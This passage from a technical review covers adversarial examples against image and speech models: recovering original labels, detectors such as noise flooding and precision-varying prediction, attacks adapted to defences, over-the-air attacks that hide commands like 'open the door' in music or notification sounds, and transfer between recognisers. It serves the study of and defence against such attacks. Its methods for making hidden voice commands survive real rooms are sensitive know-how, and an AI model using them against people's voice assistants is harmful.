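Targeted attacks make it harder to recover the original label, because they may leave the example next to regions that it never came from. Morimoto and colleagues chose as targets the labels that the model ranked second to fifth on the original image. The second attack remained untargeted, since a defender wouldn't know the original label. The results below are for CIFAR-10 with DeepFool as the second attack:

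| Rank of target label | One-step attack: average length | One-step attack: labels recovered | Carlini and Wagner's image attack: average length | Carlini and Wagner's image attack: labels recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.06 | 97% | 0.16 | 99.7% |
| 3 | 6.08 | 27% | 0.21 | 93% |
| 4 | 8.55 | 15% | 0.24 | 90% |
| 5 | 9.18 | 12% | 0.27 | 85% |

The one-step attack moves in a straight line until it reaches the target, and its perturbations become very long when the target is ranked third or lower. For the fifth-ranked label, the second attack was almost useless for identifying the images' original labels. Its recovery rate was between 12% and 17% across the three image sets, while guessing at random among CIFAR-10's nine other labels would be right 11% of the time.

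Morimoto and colleagues give two explanations. A third label's region may lie between those of the wrong label and the original one, so the example enters it first. Or the two regions may touch, but the gradient points towards a different boundary. They illustrate each explanation with one image made using t-SNE, which plots high-dimensional points on a plane. Because t-SNE can distort distances, the images make the explanations plausible but don't show how often each applies.

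A one-step attack needs a larger perturbation to gain this protection. Reaching the fifth-ranked label took one nearly nine times as large as reaching the second. Carlini and Wagner's attack kept the perturbation small even for the fifth-ranked label, but the defender could still recover 85% of the originals.

### From spoken commands to whole sentences

In their last experiment, Morimoto and his co-authors applied the method to speech. They used the convolutional network BC-ResNet-8 and ten commands from Google Speech Commands. For each of five white-box attacks, they took 1,000 recordings, 100 per command, that the network labelled correctly before the attack and wrongly after it. They left out black-box attacks because one of them, LocalSearch, fooled the network on only 0.3% of recordings.

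The second attack recovered the original command for 97.9% of the one-step examples and for between 99.6% and 100% of the others. The second attack's method made almost no difference. A ten-label command classifier is therefore much like an image classifier in this respect, at least when the attacker stops soon after crossing the boundary.

The experiment doesn't show how far the examples had overshot the boundary, because the paper gives average lengths for the second perturbations (between 0.011 and 0.316) but not for the first. The paper also doesn't state whether the attacks changed the waveform or the spectral features. It reports no targeted attacks on speech, although targeted attacks were the hardest case for images.

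Recovering a whole sentence this way would be much harder. A targeted example on DeepSpeech has crossed boundaries in many frames, and a second attack that stops at the first change may alter only one letter, leaving the defender with a slightly damaged version of the attacker's sentence. Pushing further would change more letters, but the defender would not know when the original sentence had returned.

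Compression can also remove the attacker's sentence without fully recovering the original. Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues (2018), in *ADAGIO*, made 500 targeted examples against DeepSpeech, and 92% produced the exact target. After compression with MP3 or AMR, a codec designed for speech, none did. But the word error rate, measured against what the speaker had said, was still 0.78 after MP3 and 0.67 after AMR, compared with 0.37 for the original recordings without attack or compression. Das and colleagues tested only attacks that ignored the compression, because they found attacks adapted to it were very slow and often failed to converge.

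### Detecting examples by how easily they change

Morimoto and colleagues' method assumes that a detector has already identified the input as adversarial. If it receives a clean recording, it will push that across a boundary too and return a wrong label. The detector they paired it with, *Attack as Defense* (2021), relies on the same weakness. It measures how many steps or how much time it takes to change an input's label, and flags inputs whose labels change too easily. On images, the effort needed differed greatly between clean and adversarial inputs but was similar across different kinds of adversarial example.

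Morimoto and colleagues ran this detector on new image classifiers. On CIFAR-10, with a test attack that changes pixels one after another, it caught 84% of one-step adversarial examples and 97% to 100% of three other kinds, but it also flagged 14% of clean images. If one input in a hundred were adversarial, about 94% of the flagged inputs would be clean, and the second attack would give nearly all of these a wrong label. With a test attack that needs only the model's labels, the detector flagged 4% of clean images but caught only 52% of one-step examples.

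For speech recognisers, a similar detector called noise flooding measures how much random noise it takes to change the transcript. In *Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, Zong, Chow and colleagues (2022) also considered the direction of the change. They moved recordings along the gradient of the recogniser's loss and along a random direction perpendicular to it, and recorded how much the loss and the transcript had changed at each point on a grid of 128 by 128 steps. Small movements changed both much more for targeted adversarial examples than for ordinary speech.

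Any change in the perpendicular direction must come from curvature or from the boundaries of other frames and transcripts. Zong and colleagues' detector reduces the pattern to eight numbers, which are the changes in loss and in transcript after one step forwards and one step backwards in each of the two directions. It learns the usual values from clean speech alone and flags recordings that differ too much from them. Because it combines the two directions, the results don't show how much each contributes.

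On DeepSpeech and its successor DeepSpeech2, Zong and colleagues tested 150 examples of each kind:

| Type of recording | Flagged, DeepSpeech | Flagged, DeepSpeech2 |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted adversarial | 100% | 100% |
| Untargeted adversarial, many steps | 80% | 86% |
| Untargeted adversarial, one step | 57% | 22% |
| Clean, transcribed correctly | 3% | 1% |
| Clean, transcribed with errors | 4% | 8% |
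| Clean with added noise | 6% | 5% |

Targeted examples are the easiest to detect, as expected, since a chosen sentence depends on many frames at once. Detection rates are low for one-step examples, so this kind of detector can miss the attacks that take the least work. The targeted attacks were also made without knowledge of the detector. Zong and colleagues point out that an attacker could include the shifted copies in the search and produce examples whose surroundings resemble those of clean speech.

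### Changing the arithmetic instead of the sound

Pizarro and colleagues' defence, precision-varying prediction, runs the same recogniser in 32-bit arithmetic, BF16 or a second 16-bit format, FP16, without changing the recording. FP16 rounds about eight times as finely as BF16, so it should break fewer examples made with 32-bit arithmetic, according to the overshoot formula. It did in three of the four designs. In the CTC model, 28% of the attacker's sentences failed in FP16, about a third of the share in BF16. In the fourth design, Whisper, 72% failed in FP16, somewhat more than in BF16. The formula is only a rough guide here because rounding is not random noise.

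When the recogniser picks one of the three formats at random for each recording, between 28% and 66% of the attacker's sentences fail, depending on the model. The defence can't stop much more than two thirds of them, because it picks the attacker's own format a third of the time. Even if it stopped two thirds, an attacker who could play the recording three times would have about a 70% chance of succeeding at least once.

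The method is more useful as a detector. The recogniser transcribes each recording in all three formats, and the detector measures how much the transcripts differ. Pizarro and colleagues report the probability that the transcripts differ more for a random adversarial example than for a random clean recording. A detector that guessed at random would score 0.5. This one scored between 0.91 and 0.98 on the CTC model and the recurrent encoder–decoder model, but only 0.75 to 0.86 on the Transformer and Whisper. DistriBlock, which examines the probabilities the recogniser gives to its output tokens, reached 0.94 to 0.99 on the same models. Comparing transcripts doesn't require access to those probabilities. In a test on a CTC model, it also took 0.08 seconds per recording, compared with 7.4 seconds for noise flooding.

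### Buying more overshoot

All these defences depend on adversarial examples lying close to a boundary, so an attacker can respond by moving them further past it. If clean recordings typically lie a distance D from a flat boundary, an adversarial example that overshoots by D is as hard to push back as a clean recording is to push across. Its perturbation has length 2D, which makes it 6 dB louder than one that only just reaches the boundary.

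Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Audio Adversarial Examples for Speaker Recognition*, measured this trade on a speaker identification system with ten enrolled speakers. Their white-box attack minimises the perturbation's Euclidean length, subject to a wrong speaker's score leading the right one's by a chosen margin. For a linear model, this margin is the overshoot multiplied by the length of the weight vector. They then passed the adversarial recordings through defences that the attack had not taken into account. The last four columns of the table give the share of recordings that the system identified correctly after each defence:

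| Score margin | Signal-to-noise ratio | Added noise | Smoothing | Opus compression | MP3, constant bit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 89% | 98% | 89% | 96% |
| 0 | 53 dB | 89% | 97% | 84% | 88% |
| 5 | 50 dB | 89% | 87% | 81% | 79% |
| 10 | 47 dB | 89% | 66% | 79% | 64% |
| 20 | 42 dB | 89% | 20% | 72% | 29% |
| 50 | 30 dB | 79% | 0% | 32% | 0% |

With no margin, most defences restored nearly all the speakers. A margin of 10 doubled the amplitude of the perturbation and defeated smoothing and MP3 about a third of the time. A margin of 50 defeated both almost completely, but made the perturbation 13 times as strong as with no margin. Added noise withstood the larger margins best, but it also caused errors on one clean recording in ten, which few services would accept.

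The signal-to-noise ratios also give a rough test of the flat formula. Up to a margin of 10, each extra point of margin required about the same added amplitude, as a linear model predicts. Over the whole range up to 50, the average amplitude added per point was about two and a half times as high. The linear model therefore seems to hold near this system's boundary but to underestimate the amplitude an attacker needs further out.

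Perturbations of similar loudness can overshoot the decision boundary by very different amounts. Chen and colleagues compared two attacks with signal-to-noise ratios of 31 to 33 dB. FakeBob, a black-box attack that stops early, produced an average score margin of 0.1. An attack that took ten gradient steps, continuing after the label had changed, produced a margin of 46. Smoothing restored the right speaker for 48% of the FakeBob examples and for none of the others. Loudness is therefore little help in predicting whether a perturbation will survive unless one also knows how far past the boundary it pushes the recording.

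### Attacks that take the defence into account

An attacker who knows the defence can also include it in the search, which may require less distortion than overshooting in every direction. Chen and colleagues did this for compression, computing gradients as if the codec left the sound unchanged, as Carlini and Wagner had done. The attack needed about 18 dB more distortion for MP3 with a constant bit rate, similar to the 15 dB on DeepSpeech, but at most about 4 dB more with a variable bit rate. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to variable-rate codecs changing the waveform less, which makes the approximation more accurate.

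Randomised defences make the attacker average over many random draws. Chen and colleagues' strongest defence combines adversarial training with a random grouping of similar frames. The attack on it became fully effective only with 275 draws at each of 100 steps, or 27,500 evaluations of the model, compared with 100 for adversarial training alone. An attack with a high score margin of 25 also fooled this defence almost every time, but at a signal-to-noise ratio of 16 dB, where the perturbation is much easier to hear.

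Pizarro and colleagues tested their own defence in the same way, on CTC recognisers for German. They searched for perturbations that produced the target sentence in all three number formats. Every attack succeeded, and the detector's score fell to between 0.47 and 0.48, slightly worse than guessing. The segmental signal-to-noise ratio was only 1 to 2 dB lower than for the ordinary attack. An attacker who prepares for small rounding differences evidently needs to push the recording only a little further past the boundary.

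Evading a combined detector took a much louder perturbation. This detector measures how uncertain the recogniser is about its output tokens in each of the three formats, so the attacker has to make the false sentence look as certain as real speech in all of them. The attacks still succeeded every time, but the speech-to-perturbation ratio fell from between 19 and 20 dB to between −1 and 4 dB, so the perturbation was nearly as strong as the speech or stronger. These searches ran for 1,000 steps, compared with 4,000 for the ordinary attack, so a longer search might find quieter examples. The detector again did no better than chance, so the only protection left was that anyone listening to the recording would hear the noise.

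## Adversarial sound played through a loudspeaker

None of Carlini and Wagner's adversarial examples for DeepSpeech still worked when played through a loudspeaker, because the room changes the sound before it reaches the model. The attacker's file therefore has to be far enough past the decision boundary, and in the right direction, that these changes don't move it back across.

### What a room does to a recording

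If a loudspeaker plays a single click, a microphone in the same room picks up the click and then a series of weaker echoes. This pattern is the room impulse response, h. It includes the filtering by the two devices, which usually weaken very low and very high frequencies. Any other sound is a series of clicks of different sizes, so the microphone records the sum of all their echoes. This sum is the convolution of the sound with h. For a recording x with perturbation δ, the microphone records

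y = h ∗ (x + δ) + n,

where n is background noise. The model also starts listening at an unpredictable moment, which shifts y in time.

A reflection that travels one metre farther than the direct sound arrives 2.9 milliseconds later, or about 47 samples at 16 kHz. If it has half the amplitude of the direct sound, it is 6 dB quieter. Carlini and Wagner's average perturbation was 31 dB quieter than the speech, so the reflection is 25 dB louder than the perturbation.

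Recognisers can often cope with echoes, because most of this movement runs parallel to their boundaries. The perturbation's effect is more fragile. For a flat boundary with F(x) = w·x + b, the score after playback, ignoring the noise, is

F(h ∗ x) + w·(h ∗ δ).

The first term is the score of the original speech in the same room. The second is the push towards the boundary that the perturbation keeps after playback. If the first term stays the same, an example that overshoots the boundary by 2% fails once playback weakens that push by 2%.

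In the invented classifier from the first section, the best perturbation changes each sample according to the sign of its weight. A delay of one sample, the time sound takes to travel 2.1 cm, pairs each change with the neighbouring weight instead. If neighbouring signs are unrelated, most of the changes cancel and less than 1% of the perturbation's effect remains.

Real speech models are much less sensitive to such a delay, because their spectral features depend mainly on the energy in each frequency band. But echoes do change those energies. The half-amplitude echo above raises some frequencies by 3.5 dB and lowers others by 6 dB, with peaks every 343 Hz, and the pattern shifts when either device moves.

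### One perturbation for many rooms

An attacker can prepare for playback by simulating it during the search. This method, expectation over transformation, minimises the average loss over many room responses and samples of noise:

E[ℓ(h ∗ (x + δ) + n, t)] + c‖δ‖,

where t is the target and c sets the balance between reaching it and staying quiet.

Each room gives the attacker a different boundary to cross, because its echoes change which perturbations are effective. A file that works in every room has to lie beyond all these boundaries, much as a chosen sentence has to satisfy the conditions for every frame. Suppose there are N rooms, each with a flat boundary at distance 1, and the cosine of the angle between any two of the shortest perturbations is ρ. The shortest perturbation that crosses all N boundaries has length

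√(N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)).

The extra distortion depends on how much the rooms have in common. If the directions are perpendicular (ρ = 0), the length is again √N, so 615 rooms would add 28 dB. If ρ is 0.25, the length never exceeds 2, so any number of rooms adds at most 6 dB.

If the search uses too few simulated rooms, it can find a perturbation that works only in those rooms. Kamel and colleagues argue that if a perturbation's margin is smaller than the distortion from one unmodelled reflection, the attacker needs thousands of room responses. They consider this impractical when every target needs a new search. *ClearMask* (2025) describes other approaches, including estimating the response of the actual room and using reverberation itself as the perturbation.

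### Short phrases hidden in music

In *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack*, Yakura and Sakuma (2018) made DeepSpeech transcribe music played in a meeting room as "hello world", "open the door" or "ok google". The music was a four-second clip of a Bach cello suite or an Owl City pop song. They limited the perturbation added to the music to frequencies between 1,000 and 4,000 Hz, where playback distorted it least, and optimised it over 615 room impulse responses with added white noise.

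For all six combinations, a perturbation worked in ten out of ten playbacks at a distance of about half a metre, and in ten out of ten FM radio broadcasts. The signal-to-noise ratios were between 0.2 and 13.4 dB, so the strongest perturbation had almost as much energy as the music. Perturbations that worked at least half the time could be 0.4 to 6.1 dB quieter. The pop song needed less distortion than the cello for every phrase, perhaps because some of the sung sounds helped to form the target.

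The 100% success rate is probably an overestimate. Yakura and Sakuma played 500 intermediate versions for each combination and reported the quietest one that passed all 20 tests. A version with a true success rate of 90% would pass all 20 about one time in eight, so some of the selected versions may have passed by chance.

They also tested which parts of the simulation were necessary, using "hello world". The frequency limit and white noise were enough without room responses, but the perturbation had to be 13.5 dB louder in the cello clip and 15.6 dB louder in the song. When the search simulates only noise, the perturbation has to withstand disturbances in every direction. Including room responses allows the perturbation to be tailored to the changes that rooms cause, which takes less distortion.

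Yakura and Sakuma tested each adversarial clip on 25 listeners and found that 32% to 56% heard something abnormal, although they describe the clips as almost unnoticeable. None of the listeners heard the target phrase, and at most two of the 25 picked it correctly even when given a list of eight phrases.

### Where the frames begin

In *Towards Resistant Audio Adversarial Examples* (2020), Dörr, Markert and colleagues traced part of the playback problem to how DeepSpeech cuts audio into frames, which start every 320 samples. They made four adversarial examples with Carlini and Wagner's method and added a short silence before each one. A silence of 320 or 640 samples shifted the audio by whole frames, and DeepSpeech still transcribed the target sentence. With silences of other lengths, the transcript differed from the target by up to 30 single-character edits.

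An attacker can't control this offset in a real room, since each sample lasts only 62.5 microseconds. Dörr and colleagues therefore added a random amount of silence at each step of the search. A thousand steps cover about 306 of the 320 possible offsets. Within the same distortion limit, three of the four new examples produced the exact target at every offset tested, and the fourth was at most one character off. Making an example resistant to time shifts alone seems to require little or no extra distortion.

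The method was not enough to make DeepSpeech transcribe a target sentence correctly from sound played in a room. With the loudspeaker 10 cm from the microphone, the average number of edits needed to turn the transcript into the target fell from 28.2 to 22.7, for targets of 22 to 51 characters. One example improved by only 0.3 edits. DeepSpeech also averaged 17.6 edits on the original recordings when they were played the same way, so some of the remaining errors may come from its difficulty with played-back speech in general.

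The framing problem also affects Lingvo, another recogniser. When Dörr and colleagues tested published examples against it, they found a pattern similar to DeepSpeech's, repeating every 512 samples. Examples optimised mainly to survive simulated rooms were less sensitive to the offset than examples also optimised to be imperceptible.

### Audibility and word error

Ettenhofer, Schulze and Pizzi (2023), in *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples*, measured how much more audible a perturbation becomes when it is made robust to room acoustics. They attacked a SpeechBrain recogniser using 50 recordings and four target sentences of four to nine words. At every step of the search, a neural network generated eight new room responses. The search also included noise and random time offsets. Some versions of the attack used a masking model to hide the perturbation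 beneath louder parts of the speech.

The word error rates below compare the transcript with the attacker's target, so a lower rate means a more successful attack. In the last column, 1 is the best quality and 4 the worst.

| Attack | Word error in simulated rooms | Signal-to-noise ratio | Listeners who judged it clean | Average quality rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 100% | 23 dB | 14% | 2.6 |
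| Room simulation | 37% | 16 dB | 2% | 3.7 |
| Masking | 100% | 7 dB | 36% | 1.2 |
| Room simulation and masking | 26% | 4 dB | 6% | 2.6 |

Room simulation made the basic perturbation about 7 dB louder. In the flat model above, with many rooms, this would correspond to a ρ of about 0.2. The 25 listeners noticed the difference and ranked this version worst. They ranked the combined attack as highly as the basic one, although the combined attack's perturbation was 19 dB stronger relative to the speech. Signal-to-noise ratio is therefore a poor guide to audibility when comparing an attack that uses masking with one that doesn't.

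The attacks succeeded in simulated rooms but not in a real office. At 50 cm, the attack with room simulation had a word error rate of 95% and never produced the exact target. The error rate rose to 98% at 2 metres and 99% at 3 metres. Ettenhofer and colleagues suspect that their simulation left out important effects, such as the characteristics of the loudspeaker and microphone.

Matching the simulation more closely to the office helped. By trial and error, Ettenhofer and colleagues found that simulated rooms with reverberation times (how long a sound takes to fade by 60 dB) between 0.4 and 0.5 seconds worked best. The word error rate for "Please open the door" fell to 75%, and 8.4% of playbacks produced the exact sentence. Two of the 50 recordings worked every time.

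The number of simulated room responses also mattered. In simulation, a fixed pool of 32 responses produced the exact target in 14% to 18% of tests, a pool of 128 in 46% to 48%, and new responses at every step in 86%. Using many different rooms was hardly better than varying the device positions in one room. This fits the echo calculation, in which moving a device changes which frequencies the room strengthens and weakens.

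Yakura and Sakuma's much higher success rates don't show that their method was better. They used music, shorter phrases and louder perturbations, attacked a different recogniser, and selected their examples by playing them in the test room.

### Speech tests in 2026

In *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network*, Protopopov (2026) used more than 700 simulated rooms at every step of an attack on wav2vec 2.0. The best version produced the exact target in four of ten playbacks, with a word error rate of 9%. Without room simulation, no playback succeeded and the error rate was 87%. Without random time shifts, one playback in ten succeeded and the error rate was 24%. Ten playbacks are too few for a precise success rate, but the error rates suggest that room simulation made the largest difference.

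The best version also included a penalty for audible sound. Protopopov expected this to weaken the attack, but without the penalty no playback succeeded. The penalty may have helped by lengthening the search. The search without it stopped after an hour, as soon as the attack worked in all the simulated rooms, while the search with it continued for 11.5 hours and may have moved farther from the boundary. Even with the penalty, the result sounded like noise in the recording.

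An attack that only has to cause errors may work more easily when played through a loudspeaker. In *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026), attacks made with a vocoder, which builds a waveform from speech features, gave a word error rate of 78% after indoor playback, compared with 7% for clean recordings.

Liu and colleagues report the highest success rates for chosen sentences, using short sounds played before the speech. To prepare the sounds for playback, they simulated 271 measured room responses, different devices, noise and random silences. They also shaped the sounds to resemble a phone notification or a car horn. They then tried to replace everything a person said with a phrase such as "Disable the alarm".

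In an office with 42 dB of background noise, the attack worked in 90% of playbacks against a small Whisper model and 97% against a version of OmniASR-LLM. In an apartment with 60 dB of noise, the rates were 85% and 92%. In a car, the rate for OmniASR-LLM fell from 97% with the engine off to 73% at 40 to 50 miles per hour, when the noise averaged 66 dB. Another version of the attack, which adds a phrase before the real transcript, also worked on live speech from five people.

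Kamel and colleagues suggest that an attack with a success rate above 80% across reverberation times of roughly 0.2 to 0.8 seconds would be a real advance. Liu and colleagues exceeded 80% in both rooms but did not report reverberation times, so it is unclear whether their attack meets this standard.

Disturbances that the search did not simulate can also still weaken the attack. Short clicks or claps during the sound noticeably reduced its success, while steady white noise had little effect.

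People can hear the sound that carries the attack, although the adversarial changes were 13 to 25 dB weaker than the original notification or horn. Liu and colleagues measured the background noise but did not report how loudly they played the attack. Twenty listeners rated the adversarial sounds between 2.4 and 2.9 out of 5 for naturalness, compared with 4.1 for real environmental sounds.

### Environmental sounds outdoors and in a car

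Playback tests from 2026 show that a much quieter perturbation can survive being played through the air, but they used environmental sounds such as sirens and gunshots, not speech. In *Concept-Based Adversarial Audio*, Torp, Niyigaba and Breuer (2026) attacked CLAP (Contrastive Language–Audio Pretraining) models, which match sounds with written descriptions. They optimised each perturbation against four public CLAP models at once, without simulating playback, and set a fixed limit on the change to any sample.

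Limiting the perturbation to 0.001 of full scale gave average signal-to-noise ratios of 35 to 39 dB on the two test sets. Raising the limit to 0.0025 lowered the ratios to 28 to 32 dB, making the perturbation about 7 dB louder. Tested as digital files, the louder perturbations produced the attacker's chosen class for 78% to 91% of sounds. In a separate digital test on retrained copies of one CLAP model, attack success rose consistently as the limit increased from 0.00001 to 0.01.

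Torp and colleagues played the sounds on a busy Friday evening in Hollywood and inside a parked car with the engine off. The microphone was 46 cm from a small studio loudspeaker. They report that the attack with the larger budget remained strong against the four CLAP models after playback.

The search didn't need simulated rooms, perhaps because it is designed to move the sound as far towards the chosen class as the budget allows, which can leave the sound well past the decision boundary. Carlini and Wagner's search keeps reducing the perturbation instead. The search here also has to produce only one label. At such a short distance, the direct sound is probably much stronger than the echoes, especially outdoors.

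The perturbations were much less effective against Audio Flamingo 2, a model with a separately trained audio encoder. After playback and recording on an iPhone, they produced the chosen class in 1% to 12% of tests. One of the test sets has ten classes, so random guessing would be right 10% of the time on that set. Newly generated sounds, such as a different gunshot in place of the original, did so in 18% to 19% of tests.

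### How loud the sound was, and how close

Adversarial sound played through a loudspeaker has worked most reliably over about half a metre or less, when the model had to output a single label or a short phrase. Among perturbations added to other sound, those that made a speech recogniser output a target phrase every time were much louder than those that changed a model's label for an environmental sound.

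| Test | Output the attacker wanted | Distance | Perturbation relative to carrier sound | Success after playback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yakura and Sakuma | Phrase of two or three words, from music | 50 cm | 0 to −13 dB | 100%, after selection |
| Ettenhofer and colleagues | Sentence of four to nine words, from speech | 50 cm | −16 dB | 0% without matching the room |
| Liu and colleagues | Short phrase, from a sound before speech | 10 cm indoors | −13 to −25 dB, on an audible tone or horn | 85–97% indoors |
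| Torp and colleagues | Environmental sound class | 46 cm | −28 to −32 dB | High on the four attacked models |

Greater distance makes both kinds of speech attack harder. When one loudspeaker plays the speech and perturbation together, both become quieter at the same rate, but echoes and background noise become stronger by comparison. When a separate loudspeaker plays the perturbation, moving it farther away also makes the perturbation quieter relative to the person's voice. In open air, sound from a small source becomes 6 dB quieter with each doubling of distance. Liu and colleagues' sound would have to be 26 dB louder at the loudspeaker to reach the microphone as strongly from 2 metres as it did from 10 cm. Indoors, echoes would reduce that figure, but they would also distort the sound more.

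## Perturbations carried from one speech recogniser to another

An attacker who has no access to a recogniser's parameters may have a similar model, called a surrogate. They can use the surrogate's gradients to compute a perturbation, then try it on the recogniser they want to fool. If it works there too, the perturbation has transferred. Transfer also matters to anyone who maintains a recogniser, because updating the model changes its decision boundary, and old adversarial examples may or may not cross the new one.

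### What has to line up

Suppose the surrogate and the second model both have flat boundaries near a recording. Let D be the distance to the second model's boundary, and let ρ be the cosine of the angle between the two models' shortest perturbations. A perturbation of length L in the surrogate's best direction moves the recording only ρL towards the second boundary. It therefore crosses when

L ≥ D/ρ.

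If ρ is 0.5, the perturbation has to be twice as long as one made directly on the second model, which makes it 6 dB louder. If ρ is 0.1, it has to be 20 dB louder. Two unrelated directions in the 16,000 dimensions of one second of audio typically have a cosine of about 1/126, so the attacker does no better than with random noise.

An untargeted attack transfers if the perturbation crosses a decision boundary in the second model and changes the transcription. A targeted attack transfers only if the second model gets every part of the target sentence right, and the chances of failure accumulate as they did across DeepSpeech's frames. If each of 25 characters transfers independently with probability 0.9, the whole sentence transfers 7% of the time. If the probability is 0.7, it transfers about once in 7,500 attempts. Making the perturbation louder may not help, because this moves the input along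 a straight line that can enter the target sentence's region in one model and miss it in the other.

### Copies of DeepSpeech

Abdullah, Warren and colleagues (2020), in *SoK*, tested transfer under conditions that should have favoured the attacker. They trained nine copies of DeepSpeech that differed only in random seed on LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings. They then took 98 recordings that every copy transcribed correctly and used Carlini and Wagner's attack to perturb them towards 11 target phrases, such as "open the door". They kept 17,243 examples, both quiet ones and louder ones that the attacked copy transcribed with high confidence. None produced its target phrase on another copy, even among the ten most probable transcripts.

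Copies trained from the same seed gave the same result, as did 239,968 examples from a second attack, which takes repeated gradient steps within a fixed limit and doesn't stop at the boundary. These counts overstate the evidence, because one search could contribute many versions of the same example. The first test covers at most 1,078 combinations of recording and phrase, but the lack of any success among them is still a clear result.

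Abdullah and colleagues blame the graphics cards used for training, whose calculations vary slightly from run to run. This variation explains why copies with the same seed differ, but not why the difference matters so much, since image classifiers train on the same hardware and adversarial images often transfer between them. Abdullah and others later identified factors more specific to speech, which *Watch What You Pretrain For* (Olivier, Abdullah and Raj, 2022) lists as MFCC features, recurrent layers and a large number of possible outputs.

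Transfer did occur when the target was close to the original transcript. Abdullah and colleagues chose the surrogate's second most probable transcript as the target, which for "Mary had a little lamb" might be "Mary belittled a lamb". Quiet examples transferred 6.5% of the time and loud ones 40%. With the third most probable transcript, the rates were 3% and 31%. Abdullah and colleagues attribute the higher rates for loud examples to their greater distance from the surrogate's boundary, which fits the formula above.

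Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, dispute the conclusion that transfer almost always fails. They attacked DeepSpeech 0.1.0 with the same basic method, but made the perturbations more robust to noise and much louder, with signal-to-noise ratios of about 4 to 12 dB. They tried to hide ten phrases in two-second clips of songs. Five transferred to at least one other recogniser:

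| Phrase | DeepSpeech 0.2.0 | DeepSpeech 0.3.0 | Microsoft's speech service |
|---|---|---|---|
| "where is my car" | 99% | 99% | 85% |
| "how is the weather" | 17% | 15% | 96% |
| "open the front door" | 17% | 17% | 22% |
| "open the website" | 0% | 0% | 43% |
| "turn off the light" | 0% | 0% | 95% |

Each row describes successive versions of one example, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often a new song would work. Chen and colleagues counted a success if the phrase was among the ten most probable transcripts for DeepSpeech, or the top five for Microsoft. Although the count was stricter for Microsoft, four of the five phrases did better on its commercial service than on the next version of DeepSpeech.

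Similar boundaries probably do not explain that pattern. Chen and colleagues suggest that an example transfers when it contains robust features of the target phrase. In their examples, the letters in "weather" were timed more like synthetic speech in clips of one or two seconds than in clips of four, and two-second clips gave the best results. If a perturbation this loud resembles the spoken phrase, a good recogniser may pick the phrase out of the music. The two studies are therefore compatible, since quiet perturbations depend on details of one model's boundary, while loud ones can contain something that many models recognise.

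### One word compared with a whole sentence

A targeted attack on a CIFAR-10 classifier has to produce one of ten labels. A targeted attack on a speech recogniser has to produce a particular transcript, and a vocabulary of 170,000 English words allows about 10²⁶ sequences of five words. Olivier and colleagues call attacks on transcripts "very targeted" and propose that this precision prevents transfer. A more precise target makes the perturbation depend on more of the features the surrogate has learned, so the second model has to share more of them for the attack to transfer.

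To test this on images, they made the target more precise by prescribing a ranking of labels. For a photograph of an aeroplane, the classifier might have to put "car" first, "bird" second and "frog" third. They made the perturbations on one residual network, ResNet-18, and tried them on the larger ResNet-50, using 256 images. When they prescribed only the first place, more than 30% of the attacks transferred. As they prescribed more places, the share that matched fell close to 10%, the rate expected from guessing. On ResNet-18, that share stayed above 95%.

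The score gives credit for each label in the correct place, so it didn't fall just because a complete ranking is harder to get right than a single label. Either the lower places hardly transfer, or the first place also transfers less often when the same perturbation must also order the other labels. Either explanation would support the hypothesis, although the order of several improbable labels may be unusually sensitive to small differences between networks.

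For speech, Olivier and colleagues used a less precise target. The attack had only to add the word "But" to the start of the transcript, with a perturbation 30 dB below the speech. They trained five small Conformers, which combine convolution with attention, on the same 100 hours of speech with different random seeds. The attack worked on 96% to 100% of recordings against the surrogate, the model used to compute the perturbation. Across the 20 pairs of different models, 11% to 28% of examples transferred, with an average of 18%.

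Olivier and colleagues compare the 18% with the 0% that Abdullah and colleagues found for whole phrases. The two tests differ in recogniser as well as target, because the earlier one used DeepSpeech. Trying whole sentences on the same five Conformers would have isolated the effect of precision. Still, the 18% result shows that a new seed does not always move a recogniser's boundaries out of a perturbation's reach.

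### The exception of self-supervised models

Developers typically pretrain self-supervised models such as wav2vec 2.0 to predict hidden parts of a recording from the rest, then fine-tune them, or train them further, on transcribed speech. Olivier and Raj found the first sign that targeted examples transfer between such models. Between recognisers without this pretraining, the word error rate measured against the attacker's sentence was 86% to 108%, so very little of the sentence transferred. Between two recognisers fine-tuned from the same wav2vec 2.0 encoder, it was 48% in one direction and 61% in the other.

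With Abdullah, they followed this up using 85 LibriSpeech recordings and a stronger attack. The search combined the losses of two surrogates, wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, another self-supervised model, and used a third model to choose the best version of each perturbation. Olivier and colleagues then tested the examples on 12 other recognisers. They define the success rate as one minus the word error rate against the target, so it is roughly the share of the attacker's words that came out right. These are seven of the results:

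| Recogniser | Speech used for pretraining | Success, perturbation at −30 dB | Success, perturbation at −22 dB |
|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT, extra large | Audiobooks | 81% | 96% |
| Data2Vec, large | Audiobooks | 66% | 86% |
| wav2vec 2.0, large | Audiobooks | 51% | 49% |
| WavLM, base | Audiobooks and other sources | 22% | 23% |
| wav2vec 2.0, large | Common Voice | 20% | 36% |
| Speech2Text | None | 7% | 2% |
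| SpeechBrain Transformer | None | 6% | 1% |

The 81% success rate is per word. If words failed independently, fewer than a fifth of eight-word sentences would transfer in full. Language models also contributed to the success, because they favour probable word sequences and can repair a nearly correct sentence. In the nine recognisers that had one, it added 8 to 17 percentage points.

The four models without self-supervised pretraining still made many mistakes, with word error rates of 63% to 91% measured against what the speaker said. The perturbation pushed the recordings out of the correct region but not into the one the attacker wanted. Making it 8 dB louder lowered the success rate on all four. The perturbation's direction was evidently wrong for these models, and no reasonable increase in its length would have made up for that.

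To check that pretraining was the cause, Olivier and colleagues trained two wav2vec 2.0 networks on transcribed speech alone. They measured success at the character level, where two unrelated sentences score about 15% to 20%. Examples moved between separately pretrained models, all fine-tuned on the full 960 hours of transcribed speech, scored 25% to 47%. Examples from these models scored only 7% to 11% on the two networks without pretraining. Examples made on those two networks scored 2% to 3% on the pretrained models, and 19% and 23% when moved from one of the two to the other.

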